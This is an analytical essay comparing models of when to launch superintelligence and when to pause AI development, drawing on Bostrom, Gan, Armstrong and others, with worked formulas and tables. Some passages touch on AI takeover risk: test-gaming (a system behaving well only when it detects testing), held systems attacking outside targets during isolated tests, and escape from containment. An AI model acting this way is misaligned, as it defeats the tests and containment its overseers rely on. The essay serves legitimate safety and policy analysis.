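Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who already exist, and it compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. These people will die even if humanity doesn't build it, so their situation is more like that of a patient with severe heart disease than that of someone who can avoid harm by declining to play Russian roulette. It may also make sense for such a patient to wait for a better surgeon.

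His break-even risk of 97% comes from a calculation that leaves out the option of waiting. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore x < 97%

The 1,400-year life expectancy comes from holding everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

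### The best time to launch

Waiting makes sense if safety research is lowering the risk. Bostrom's timing model uses these quantities:

- m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
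- t is the number of years until the launch.

The launch risk after t years is then p = p0 × e^(−rt).

Consider the effect of waiting slightly longer. The launch risk falls by r × p per year, and avoiding that risk saves lives worth 1/m1 = 1,400 years each. People also live through the waiting time itself, which adds one year of life per year. But each of them has a yearly chance m0 of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − p)/m1 years it would have given them on average. The best moment to launch comes when the gains from waiting no longer exceed the loss:

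> r × p/m1 + 1 = m0 × (1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging gives the launch risk at that moment:

> p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Setting p0 × e^(−rt) equal to this and solving for t gives the best waiting time:

> t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the answer is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If the risk that a launch kills everyone falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for people now alive is when that risk reaches 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, it is already below that, so launching at once is best for them. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

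The formula closely resembles Binder's but uses ordinary deaths instead of existential disasters, which raises the background hazard from perhaps 0.1% a year to 2.5%. With a hazard of 0.1% and an initial risk of 20%, Binder's best wait was 30 years.

Bostrom's waiting times also depend on the speed of safety research.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
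|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk while people keep dying. When it is fast, the danger is nearly gone after a year or two, so there is no reason to wait longer. Launching early is much safer in the fast case. If the risk starts at 50%, it is still 50% at launch when safety improves by 1% a year, but only 1% when safety improves by 90% a year.

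The formula assumes steady progress and a known level of risk. Bostrom drops both assumptions in later models, where research speeds up once AGI exists and where tests give some indication of how dangerous it is.

It probably also exaggerates the cost of a short wait. If everyone had a 2.5% chance of dying each year, about 200 million people would die annually. The actual rate is lower because most people are far from old age. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If the formula uses 0.75% and everything else stays the same, the launch risk at the best moment drops from 19% to 6%, and the best wait from an initial risk of 20% rises from eight months to 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but the best wait would still be years rather than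 months.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. The following results all assume that the launch risk falls by 10% a year.

| How years of life count | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Launch risk after the wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% less for each year further away | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
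| Same discount, life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Same discount, life after launch ten times as good | none | 4.1 years | 32% |
| Same discount, life twice as good, some risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting future years alone favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add but barely reduces the loss from an early death. But if life after the launch is sufficiently better, discounting favours launching sooner, because each year of waiting postpones that better life.

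Improving that life further has a limited effect. Even if it were infinitely good, waiting would remain worthwhile at this discount rate until the launch risk fell to 34%, because anyone killed in the launch would never enjoy it.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. For such people, an extra decade is worth more when they expect to live 30 years than when they expect to live 1,390. He uses a moderate level of risk aversion drawn from health economics research, which adds between one and two years to the wait in the 20% and 50% cases.

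### Old and young

Using an average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict of interest between people with few years left to live and people with many. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the same formula, the best launch time for someone with ten years left is after about four months, when the risk is 48%. For someone with sixty years left, it is after almost 13 years, when the risk has fallen to 13%.

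Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off tends to favour haste, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says their average remaining life expectancy is still lower than in rich countries.

The conclusion changes if a life is complete at about seventy. The young then have the strongest claim, because a reckless launch could stop them from reaching that age, and any centuries of life after seventy would count for little. Bostrom admits that the best launch date would then be significantly later, but he rejects this view of life. He thinks it appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, very old people value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged eighty and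 over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

### When the benefit is money

The economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but in his basic model AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives. Suppose that while society uses the AI, consumption grows by 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Another year of growth is worthwhile as long as people would accept a 1% chance of death in exchange for a 10% rise in consumption.

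How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Suppose they initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of income is equally valuable (logarithmic utility), they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer if they survive but carries a 33% cumulative chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of about 4%. If each doubling is worth a quarter as much as the one before, they should stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2%.

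Someone can accept a large risk for a longer life and still refuse almost any risk for wealth, because people have less use for extra money as they get richer but still want to live. Jones also considers AI that reduces mortality, and Bostrom notes that this greatly increases the risk worth taking. The case for haste therefore relies much more on cures than on economic growth.

### Killing most people to save the rest

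In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his formulas can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. This led to an awkward objection about a technology that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet it gives the same average life expectancy as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The same problem arises at lower levels of risk, since a 19% chance that everyone dies is equal in the timing model to the certain death of 19% of people.

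Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only that life expectancy would rise. He thinks calling the risk acceptable would be misleading, because the calculation ignores, among other things, how gains and losses are distributed. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers are the same. A lottery also gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which many egalitarians oppose.

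These replies show that the two cases differ, but they don't do much to defend the gamble. A company that launches a system it believes might kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue. The lottery's survivors could also have children and rebuild, whereas nobody could after a failed launch, so anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to consider the gamble worse.

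In the model, death is also the worst possible result of a failed launch. Bostrom points out that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But survivors could also face lives worse than death, a possibility the formula cannot represent.

### Consent

Unlike a heart patient, who can refuse surgery, nobody can opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure.

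When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can help him make it. He said the same analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI, and that the actual decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a developer may act on the result. That question is harder because the interests of old and young conflict, so no single date is best for everyone.

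Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to a thousand. He offers no survey, but many people clearly care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Some want their grandchildren to outlive them by many decades. Bostrom thinks such concerns largely cancel out, since young people also want their parents to live longer.

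That reply doesn't cover people who care about future generations. Critics point to climate policy and nuclear waste rules as evidence that governments care about those generations. Bostrom counters that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Both points can be right, because people may give future generations much less weight than themselves and still regard extinction as a terrible loss.

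### Longer lives by other means

The calculations also assume that a successful launch extends life enormously and that little else will. If the extension is very long, its exact length hardly affects the best wait. With safety improving by 10% a year and an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is just over nine years whether people would then live for 1,400 years or a million. But if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait would be almost 20 years.

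Waiting also becomes more attractive if medicine improves without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI systems for medical research. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, so that later medicine might revive them. They think these methods together offer the sick better odds than a rushed launch, which they expect to kill everyone. Even at a 99% initial risk, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 16 years if safety improves by 10% a year, and 36 years if it improves by 1%.

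Bostrom accepts that medical progress could make the best launch date much later. In one of his examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then reasonably wait fifty years for a much safer launch, because fewer of them would die during those fifty years than now die in ten. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

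Even if ordinary medicine only doubled remaining life expectancy, to 80 years, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would rise from nine years to 15, and the risk at launch would fall to 10%.

### The best date and the safest date

To see how the two moral views disagree, suppose that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, that safety research lowers this risk by 10% a year, and that other existential risks total 0.1% a year.

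| Launch after | Launch risk | Total risk of extinction | Life expectancy of people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 19% | 910 years |
| 19.6 years | 6% | 8% | 819 years |
| 38 years | 1% | 5% | 560 years |

A launch after 9.4 years is best for people now alive, according to Bostrom's formula, and a launch after 38 years is safest for humanity. If ordinary causes killed 2.5% of those still living each year, more than three-fifths of the people now alive would die before the 38-year launch.

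Bostrom doesn't claim that the date in the second row is the right one. He told critics that he would not endorse the interests of existing people as the only standard, but that those interests may be one part of a more plausible moral view. He had planned a companion analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside and says he may never write it. Haggstrom is infuriated that Bostrom can disown the paper's conclusions as just the results of a calculation, and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first. Haggstrom also dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

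Even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference. People alive today have a tenth less life expectancy in the third row than in the second, but researchers get another ten years and the total risk of extinction falls from 19% to 8%.

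## Whether to pause early or at the threshold

A developer who has chosen a launch date must still decide how to spend the time before it. With ten years to wait, the developer could take all ten to reach AGI, or reach it in two and study the finished system for eight. Bostrom advises hurrying and then pausing, on the assumption that time spent with the real system is worth much more than time spent before it exists, at least at first. Gan compares start dates for a pause and finds that, on most assumptions, it is best to stop immediately or very soon.

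### The expected surge in safety progress

In Bostrom's multiphase model, the rate of safety progress varies by stage, whereas in his simpler model it is steady. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners and don't know what design it will have. Once it exists, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of rapid progress, because researchers can run the system under restrictions, look for faults while slowly raising its capabilities, build oversight into its actual weights and use its abilities in their own work. Progress then slows because the easiest discoveries come first.

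| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Fall over the whole stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% in five years |
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% |
| Slow progress | unlimited | 2% | |

Researchers working with the real system remove 48% of the launch risk in the first 1.3 years. Without it, they would remove 5% of the remaining risk each year and need almost 13 years to reach the same reduction.

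Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The experiments with automated researchers make a surge plausible for well-defined problems, but less so for open questions. The very rapid stage is also too short for researchers to finish even one round of experiments if a round takes nine months.

### How long to pause

Bostrom then looks for the pause that is best for people now alive, again assuming a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after a successful launch, and some risk aversion. The initial risk in the next table is the chance that AGI would kill everyone if it already existed and were launched today. Here, research lowers that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives, so the risk is already lower when the pause begins.

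| Years until AGI | Pause if initial risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 1 month | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Bostrom reports 56 combinations of risk and safety progress. In 12, the best choice is to launch as soon as AGI is ready. In 32 of the other 44, the best pause ends exactly when one of the stages ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. His recommendation of "months or a small number of years" therefore depends heavily on how long he assumed fast progress would last. Someone who expects researchers to keep making fast progress for three years should probably plan for a pause of about three years.

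The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate. With AGI already available and an initial risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. It would be 2.6 years if the death rate doubled during the pause, and 18 years if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year. With that lower death rate and a discount rate of only 1.5%, it would be almost 34 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in deaths is more likely than a sudden fall, because systems close to AGI might spread biological weapons or provoke a war, while new medicines need years of trials.

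### What the faster first phase achieves

Bostrom next lets the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI, even to zero. In 34 of the 42 cases with such a period, the best plan is to launch before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

The launch risks don't support a rapid push, even though this seems to. The figures below use his assumptions of a 50% initial risk and safety progress of 5% a year before AGI.

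| Years until AGI at the ordinary pace | Launch and risk at the ordinary pace, with the best pause | Launch and risk with the fastest arrival, then the best pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | after 6.3 years, 20% | after 1.3 years, 26% |
| 10 | after 11.3 years, 16% | after 1.3 years, 26% |
| 20 | after 20.9 years, 10% | after 1.3 years, 26% |

Pushing quickly to AGI always makes the launch more dangerous, because it skips research people would have done beforehand. When AGI is twenty years away, pushing more than doubles the risk. It is still the better choice in Bostrom's model, because people now alive would otherwise spend those years ageing and dying. For someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction, the best choice in the same model is to reach AGI at the ordinary pace and then pause, probably for longer than Bostrom suggests.

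A push can reduce the risk if something outside the developer's control fixes the launch date. Suppose somebody will launch in exactly five years whatever happens, and AGI would take all five years to arrive. If the initial risk is 50%, the risk at launch would be 39%. If the developer reaches AGI 1.3 years sooner and spends that time studying it, the risk falls to 22%. Without the system, researchers would have removed only about 6% of the risk in those 1.3 years. When the launch date is fixed, doing more of the research after AGI arrives helps if research goes faster then, as long as the system does no harm before launch.

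Bostrom doubts that anyone can change AGI's arrival date very much, because he thinks it depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He thinks company leaders or governments may be able to choose the pause more deliberately. He also thinks a small change in the length of the pause matters more than an equally small change in the arrival date. The pause is therefore the more practical half of his advice, and developers can follow it without rushing to reach AGI.

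### Letting test results decide

Nobody will know the launch risk as exactly as it is given in these tables, so Bostrom also considers a developer who starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. The developer tests the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the danger. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so the developer learns little from one pass, but several failures in a row are strong evidence of danger.

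When a developer can run tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. If AGI is available now and progress in the moderate stage is 5% a year, a developer without tests should wait 3.9 years. With tests, the wait averages 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Testing lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%.

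Testing doesn't always lower the risk. If progress in the moderate stage is 10% a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the launch risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom's decision-maker accepts the extra risk in exchange for an earlier launch, but a developer who cared only about safety would have no reason to.

These results also assume that the system behaves the same in a test as it would after launch. A system that behaved well only when it noticed it was being tested would pass much more often than it should, given how dangerous it really is.

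### Gan's comparison of start dates

Gan studies a 12-month pause during the takeoff described earlier, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. To compare start dates, Gan assumes that the developer gives safety research all the computing power it had been using to make AI more capable. This raises safety's share of computing power from 5% to 55%, but safety research goes only 2.16 times as fast because each extra chip helps less than the last. After the pause, the developer follows its original schedule a year late, so the accumulated chips don't cause a rebound.

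If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their full value, the best time to pause is the first day. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 15%. In the 12-month pause that lowered it only to 40%, safety research continued at its usual speed. Gan then varies these two assumptions. Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, reaching three times its initial rate by the end of takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start may no longer apply by the end.

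| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

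Tripling research productivity isn't enough on its own to justify delaying the pause, because an immediate pause already removes 89% of all later hazard. More productive research could remove only part of the remaining 11%, and waiting for it would leave models built in the meantime without the extra protection.

When knowledge also fades, the immediate pause removes only about two-thirds of the last model's hazard, so there is more to gain from waiting. By month 9.2, research is about 22% more productive than at the start, and there is less development left to make its findings out of date. The same 12 months of work therefore gives every later model 39% more protection. But by then the developer has passed through about 6% of the total hazard without that protection, and the model in use during the pause is nearly four times as dangerous as the first one. The gain from waiting exceeds these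 losses by only 3.1 points.

Even this later pause comes early in terms of capability, because progress in Gan's scenario is slow at first. By month 9.2, AI has covered less than a fifth of the distance from automating software engineering to dominating human experts.

A slower takeoff makes waiting more attractive. In a 36-month takeoff where productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best pause starts in month 26 and lowers the risk by 50 points, compared with 43.8 for an immediate pause. If productivity stays constant and no knowledge fades, it is still best to pause on the first day.

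Very late pauses still do harm. In Gan's original 18-month scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, a pause stops helping after about month 16. Moving all the capability researchers' computing power to safety makes that limit less than a month later. If the developer gives all its computing power to customers instead, safety research goes half as fast as usual, and the limit is month 14.8.

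A limit on monthly danger can again change the best date to start a pause. Suppose that productivity triples, half the knowledge fades, and a regulator caps the hazard rate at 0.15 a month, or about a 14% chance of catastrophe within a month. A 12-month pause then has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, because an earlier pause loses too much of its protection to keep the final models under the limit, and a later one starts after the developer has already exceeded it. The best permitted start lowers the risk by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 without the limit, so a rule against very dangerous months can increase the total risk.

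### Where the threshold falls

Gan's and Bostrom's recommendations may be more similar than they look. The takeoff Gan describes begins with an AI that can already do all software engineering. If that AI can also do much of the work of alignment research, Gan's immediate pause is also a pause at the threshold.

Current evidence suggests that AI will become good at engineering somewhat before it develops good research judgement. If so, a pause at the start of takeoff would give human researchers AIs that are excellent programmers but offer few new ideas. Gan accounts for this only by letting productivity rise smoothly. If productivity instead jumps when AI learns to choose its own research questions, it could be better to start the pause later than any of the times in the table.

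Gan is also more optimistic than Bostrom about research before such a jump. In Gan's scenario, safety research at the usual level of effort removes 64% of later hazard per year from the beginning. In Bostrom's model, research before AGI removes 5% or 10% a year, and the rate reaches 70% only in the best few months. Most of what an early pause can achieve depends on whether Gan's or Bostrom's figures for early research are closer to the truth, and none of them were measured.

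### The danger of a system held back

The larger disagreement is over whether AI is dangerous during the pause. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so the only harm from waiting is that people keep ageing, dying and missing out on a better life. In Gan's model, the AI that the developer holds on to can also cause a catastrophe during the pause, at a hazard rate that rises steeply with its capability.

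Gan and Bostrom differ partly because they mean different things by a pause. Gan's developer stops improving its AI but keeps selling access to the latest model. Bostrom's developer has AGI but hasn't released it on a large scale. A company could do both by stopping development and withdrawing its strongest model from customers.

To see how much danger Bostrom's pause could tolerate, suppose that the held system causes a catastrophe at some constant rate c per year. With a launch risk of p, falling at a rate r, Binder's condition for a useful wait becomes

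> r × p > c × (1 − p)

The next table applies it at the start of each stage, for a system that would have a 20% launch risk on the day it was finished. The last column shows when the model in Gan's scenario becomes that dangerous, with the scenario's hazards scaled down so that the whole takeoff carries a 20% risk instead of 75%.

| Stage of the pause | Launch risk at its start | Highest monthly hazard at which waiting helps | Month in which Gan's model reaches that hazard |
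|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 20% | 2.5% | 17 |
| Fast progress | 14% | 0.4% | 13 |
| Moderate progress (5% a year) | 10% | 0.05% | 2 |

A developer with an AI from early in takeoff could therefore wait through the whole surge and perhaps for years afterwards. With an AI from month 15, it should stop waiting after 3.6 months, and with one from the last few weeks, it shouldn't wait at all. The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions, but a small monthly risk is enough to make a long pause counterproductive once safety progress has slowed.

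The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems acted on the outside world during testing, are evidence that a system can cause harm before it is released to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in a test that was supposed to be isolated.

But these incidents are weak evidence of how often a held system would cause a catastrophe, because the systems involved could not take over. A developer can also run fewer copies of a held system, cut its connections and watch it more closely than one that serves millions of people. Gan's figures may therefore be too high for a system that only its developer uses.

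The developer cannot remove all the danger without giving up much of the benefit. Bostrom expects the surge because researchers can run the system, probe it and put it to work. But if thousands of copies are doing alignment research with access to the company's code, the system is already in use in the way that matters most for takeover. If the developer turns it off, researchers can still examine its weights, but they lose its help and learn less about its behaviour.

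Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence might enter the economy through many small steps rather than a single launch, and he expects his main points to apply in that case too. His claim that people learn faster from more capable systems does still apply, but his assumption that waiting is harmless does not. Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth for a system near takeover capability that is doing a lot of work inside its developer's laboratory. Bostrom's seems adequate for a much weaker, well-contained system.

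### Choosing when to stop

Gan's condition for preferring a later pause to an earlier one, when both last equally long, can be put in words:

> extra protection for the models that come after the later pause > protection lost by the models between the two dates + extra danger while holding a stronger model

The case for waiting until the threshold to pause is stronger if later research is more productive or early knowledge goes out of date quickly. It is weaker if the models built in the meantime, or the one the developer would have to hold during the pause, are more dangerous.

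The condition assumes that the developer will stop on the later date. Suppose instead that it could certainly stop now but might fail to stop later, and that failing would leave the risk at the full-speed level of 75%. In Gan's most favourable 18-month case, pausing now lowers the risk by 44.8 percentage points and pausing in month 9.2 lowers it by 47.9. Waiting is then better only if the chance of stopping later is above 44.8/47.9, or about 94%. With the 36-month takeoff, the chance must be above 88%.

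Bostrom's assumptions lead to a very different answer. A 1.3-year pause before AGI, with research lowering the risk by 5% a year, removes about 6% of the launch risk. The same pause after AGI arrives removes 48%. If only one pause is possible and holding the system before launch is harmless, waiting for the later pause is better even with only a 14% chance of achieving it.

Much of the argument about timing depends on this difference between 14% and 94%. Someone who thinks current research achieves little should wait for the later pause, even at a large risk of missing it, while someone who thinks it already achieves a lot should take the pause available now.

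An early pause can also affect the chance of a later one. Bostrom worries that people will find a premature pause pointless and be less willing to stop when it would help. But an early pause could also make a later one more likely, because a company that has stopped once knows how to do it and has shown others that it can. The percentages above don't include either effect.

Suppose a leading developer's agents do nearly all the engineering in its alignment research, while people still choose the research questions. The developer expects that in nine months a stronger model will also be able to choose those questions well. It can pause once, for a year.

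One reason to pause later is that the researchers would have a better AI assistant. Another is that much of their present work is fixing faults specific to the current model, and the next one may make those fixes useless. However, the stronger model will also be much better at breaking into computers, and the company has not yet shown that it can contain the one it has. Its managers promise to stop in nine months, but nobody outside the company could hold them to that, and by then they would be giving up a more valuable product.

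The developer should probably pause now. Even with tripled productivity and fading knowledge, the advantage of waiting was only about three points in Gan's 18-month scenario, and a slightly unreliable promise would cancel it. The developer should also spend the year on research that is likely to outlast the current model.

The answer would change if present research had almost stopped producing results, the stronger model could work in a laboratory that had withstood serious attempts to break out, and an outside body had the power to halt training on the agreed date. In that case, the developer should continue at its ordinary pace and pause when the stronger model arrives.

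## Rivals and the size of the lead

The developer choosing between a pause now and a pause in nine months had no rivals. If a competitor were a few months behind, a developer that paused might lose first place and much of the commercial reward, while everyone would share the reduction in risk. The best pace for a single planner controlling all AI development can therefore be a bad choice for a developer with competitors, even if the two agree about every danger.

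Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the difference. Three equally capable companies go through the takeoff described earlier (18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed). A planner who sets one pace for all three, and wants to maximise their combined value, accepts another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A company deciding for itself accepts the month only if the same delay by all three would lower the hazard by about 0.083, which is 33 times as much:

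> N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is three times the planner's figure because a company that delays alone removes only a third as much hazard. The second term is ten times larger and represents the prize the company might lose. The planner ignores the prize because one of the three companies will win it however fast they move.

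Gan chose κ to make the companies race at full speed, so the calculation shows how attractive the prize must be to explain such a race, not how attractive it really is. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a company demands about seven times as much as the planner. The planner considers only the companies' interests, and one who also counted everyone else's lives would presumably go slower still.

### Trading safety for speed

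Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, developed an early model of a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
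4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

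If two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, both choose a safety level of 50%. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. Because its AI works only half the time, this adds half a point to its chance of winning with an AI that works. The cut also makes its AI a point less likely to work, which takes half a point off that chance because the team wins half the time. The two effects cancel out, so neither team wants to change, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, n teams without information choose a safety level of s = μ/(e × n), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

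The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity always adds to the danger, and extra teams usually do. Information also adds to it, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. The danger falls if skill matters more relative to cutting corners. With μ = 2, the three figures for two teams with maximum enmity drop to 0%, 33% and 42%.

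When everyone knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to complete safety. The closest races are therefore the most dangerous. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead uses its whole lead for safety and has a safety level of 0.3.

### When one developer slows down

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, one team can make the race much safer by committing to caution. Suppose one of the two teams in the worked example publicly and irrevocably promises complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but the results follow from their assumptions. The other team can then be more careful and still usually win, so its best safety level rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The team that made the promise also benefits, because it ends up with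 a working AI a third of the time instead of a quarter. But it would do better if it could secretly break the promise and cut its safety to about 70%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, reports that if one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

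They also find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well try to win. In smaller markets, giving each firm more resources brings AGI sooner but can make it safer, because the firm can do more safety work.

In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than restraint by all three.

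| Who slows down | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One company, almost to a stop | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 47% |
| All three, to the planner's preferred pace | 6% |

At the planner's pace, takeoff lasts 69 months and each company spends only 0.06% of its computing power on making AI more capable. If one company does this alone, its rivals reduce their own share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, about 14 from that company's own slowdown and only four from its rivals' response.

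Rivals might even speed up. In Gan's model, when one of three equal companies slows down slightly, the other two speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each company receives regardless of who wins, and slow down if it is worth more.

The benefit from a company's own slowdown depends on Gan's assumption that each company produces a third of the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that the danger depends only on the most advanced technology, so if two firms are level and one stops, the danger continues unchanged until the other stops too. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for companies that are level, since any of them could lose control of its models. A company far behind would probably reduce the danger only a little by slowing down, and most of the benefit would have to come from its influence on others.

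### Whether rivals follow

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men and ask what would enable two firms to stop.

In their model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. A firm keeps going as long as

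> growth rate of its profits from advancing, with the rival standing still > hazard rate

Some of that growth is market share taken from the rival. Suppose advancing makes AI 30% a year more profitable, and a firm whose rival stands still gains another 50% a year by taking customers. Each firm may then continue until the hazard rate reaches 0.8 a year, which means a 55% chance of catastrophe within a year if it stays there. But because both firms are advancing, neither gains customers. If they could stop together, they would do so when the hazard rate reached 0.3.

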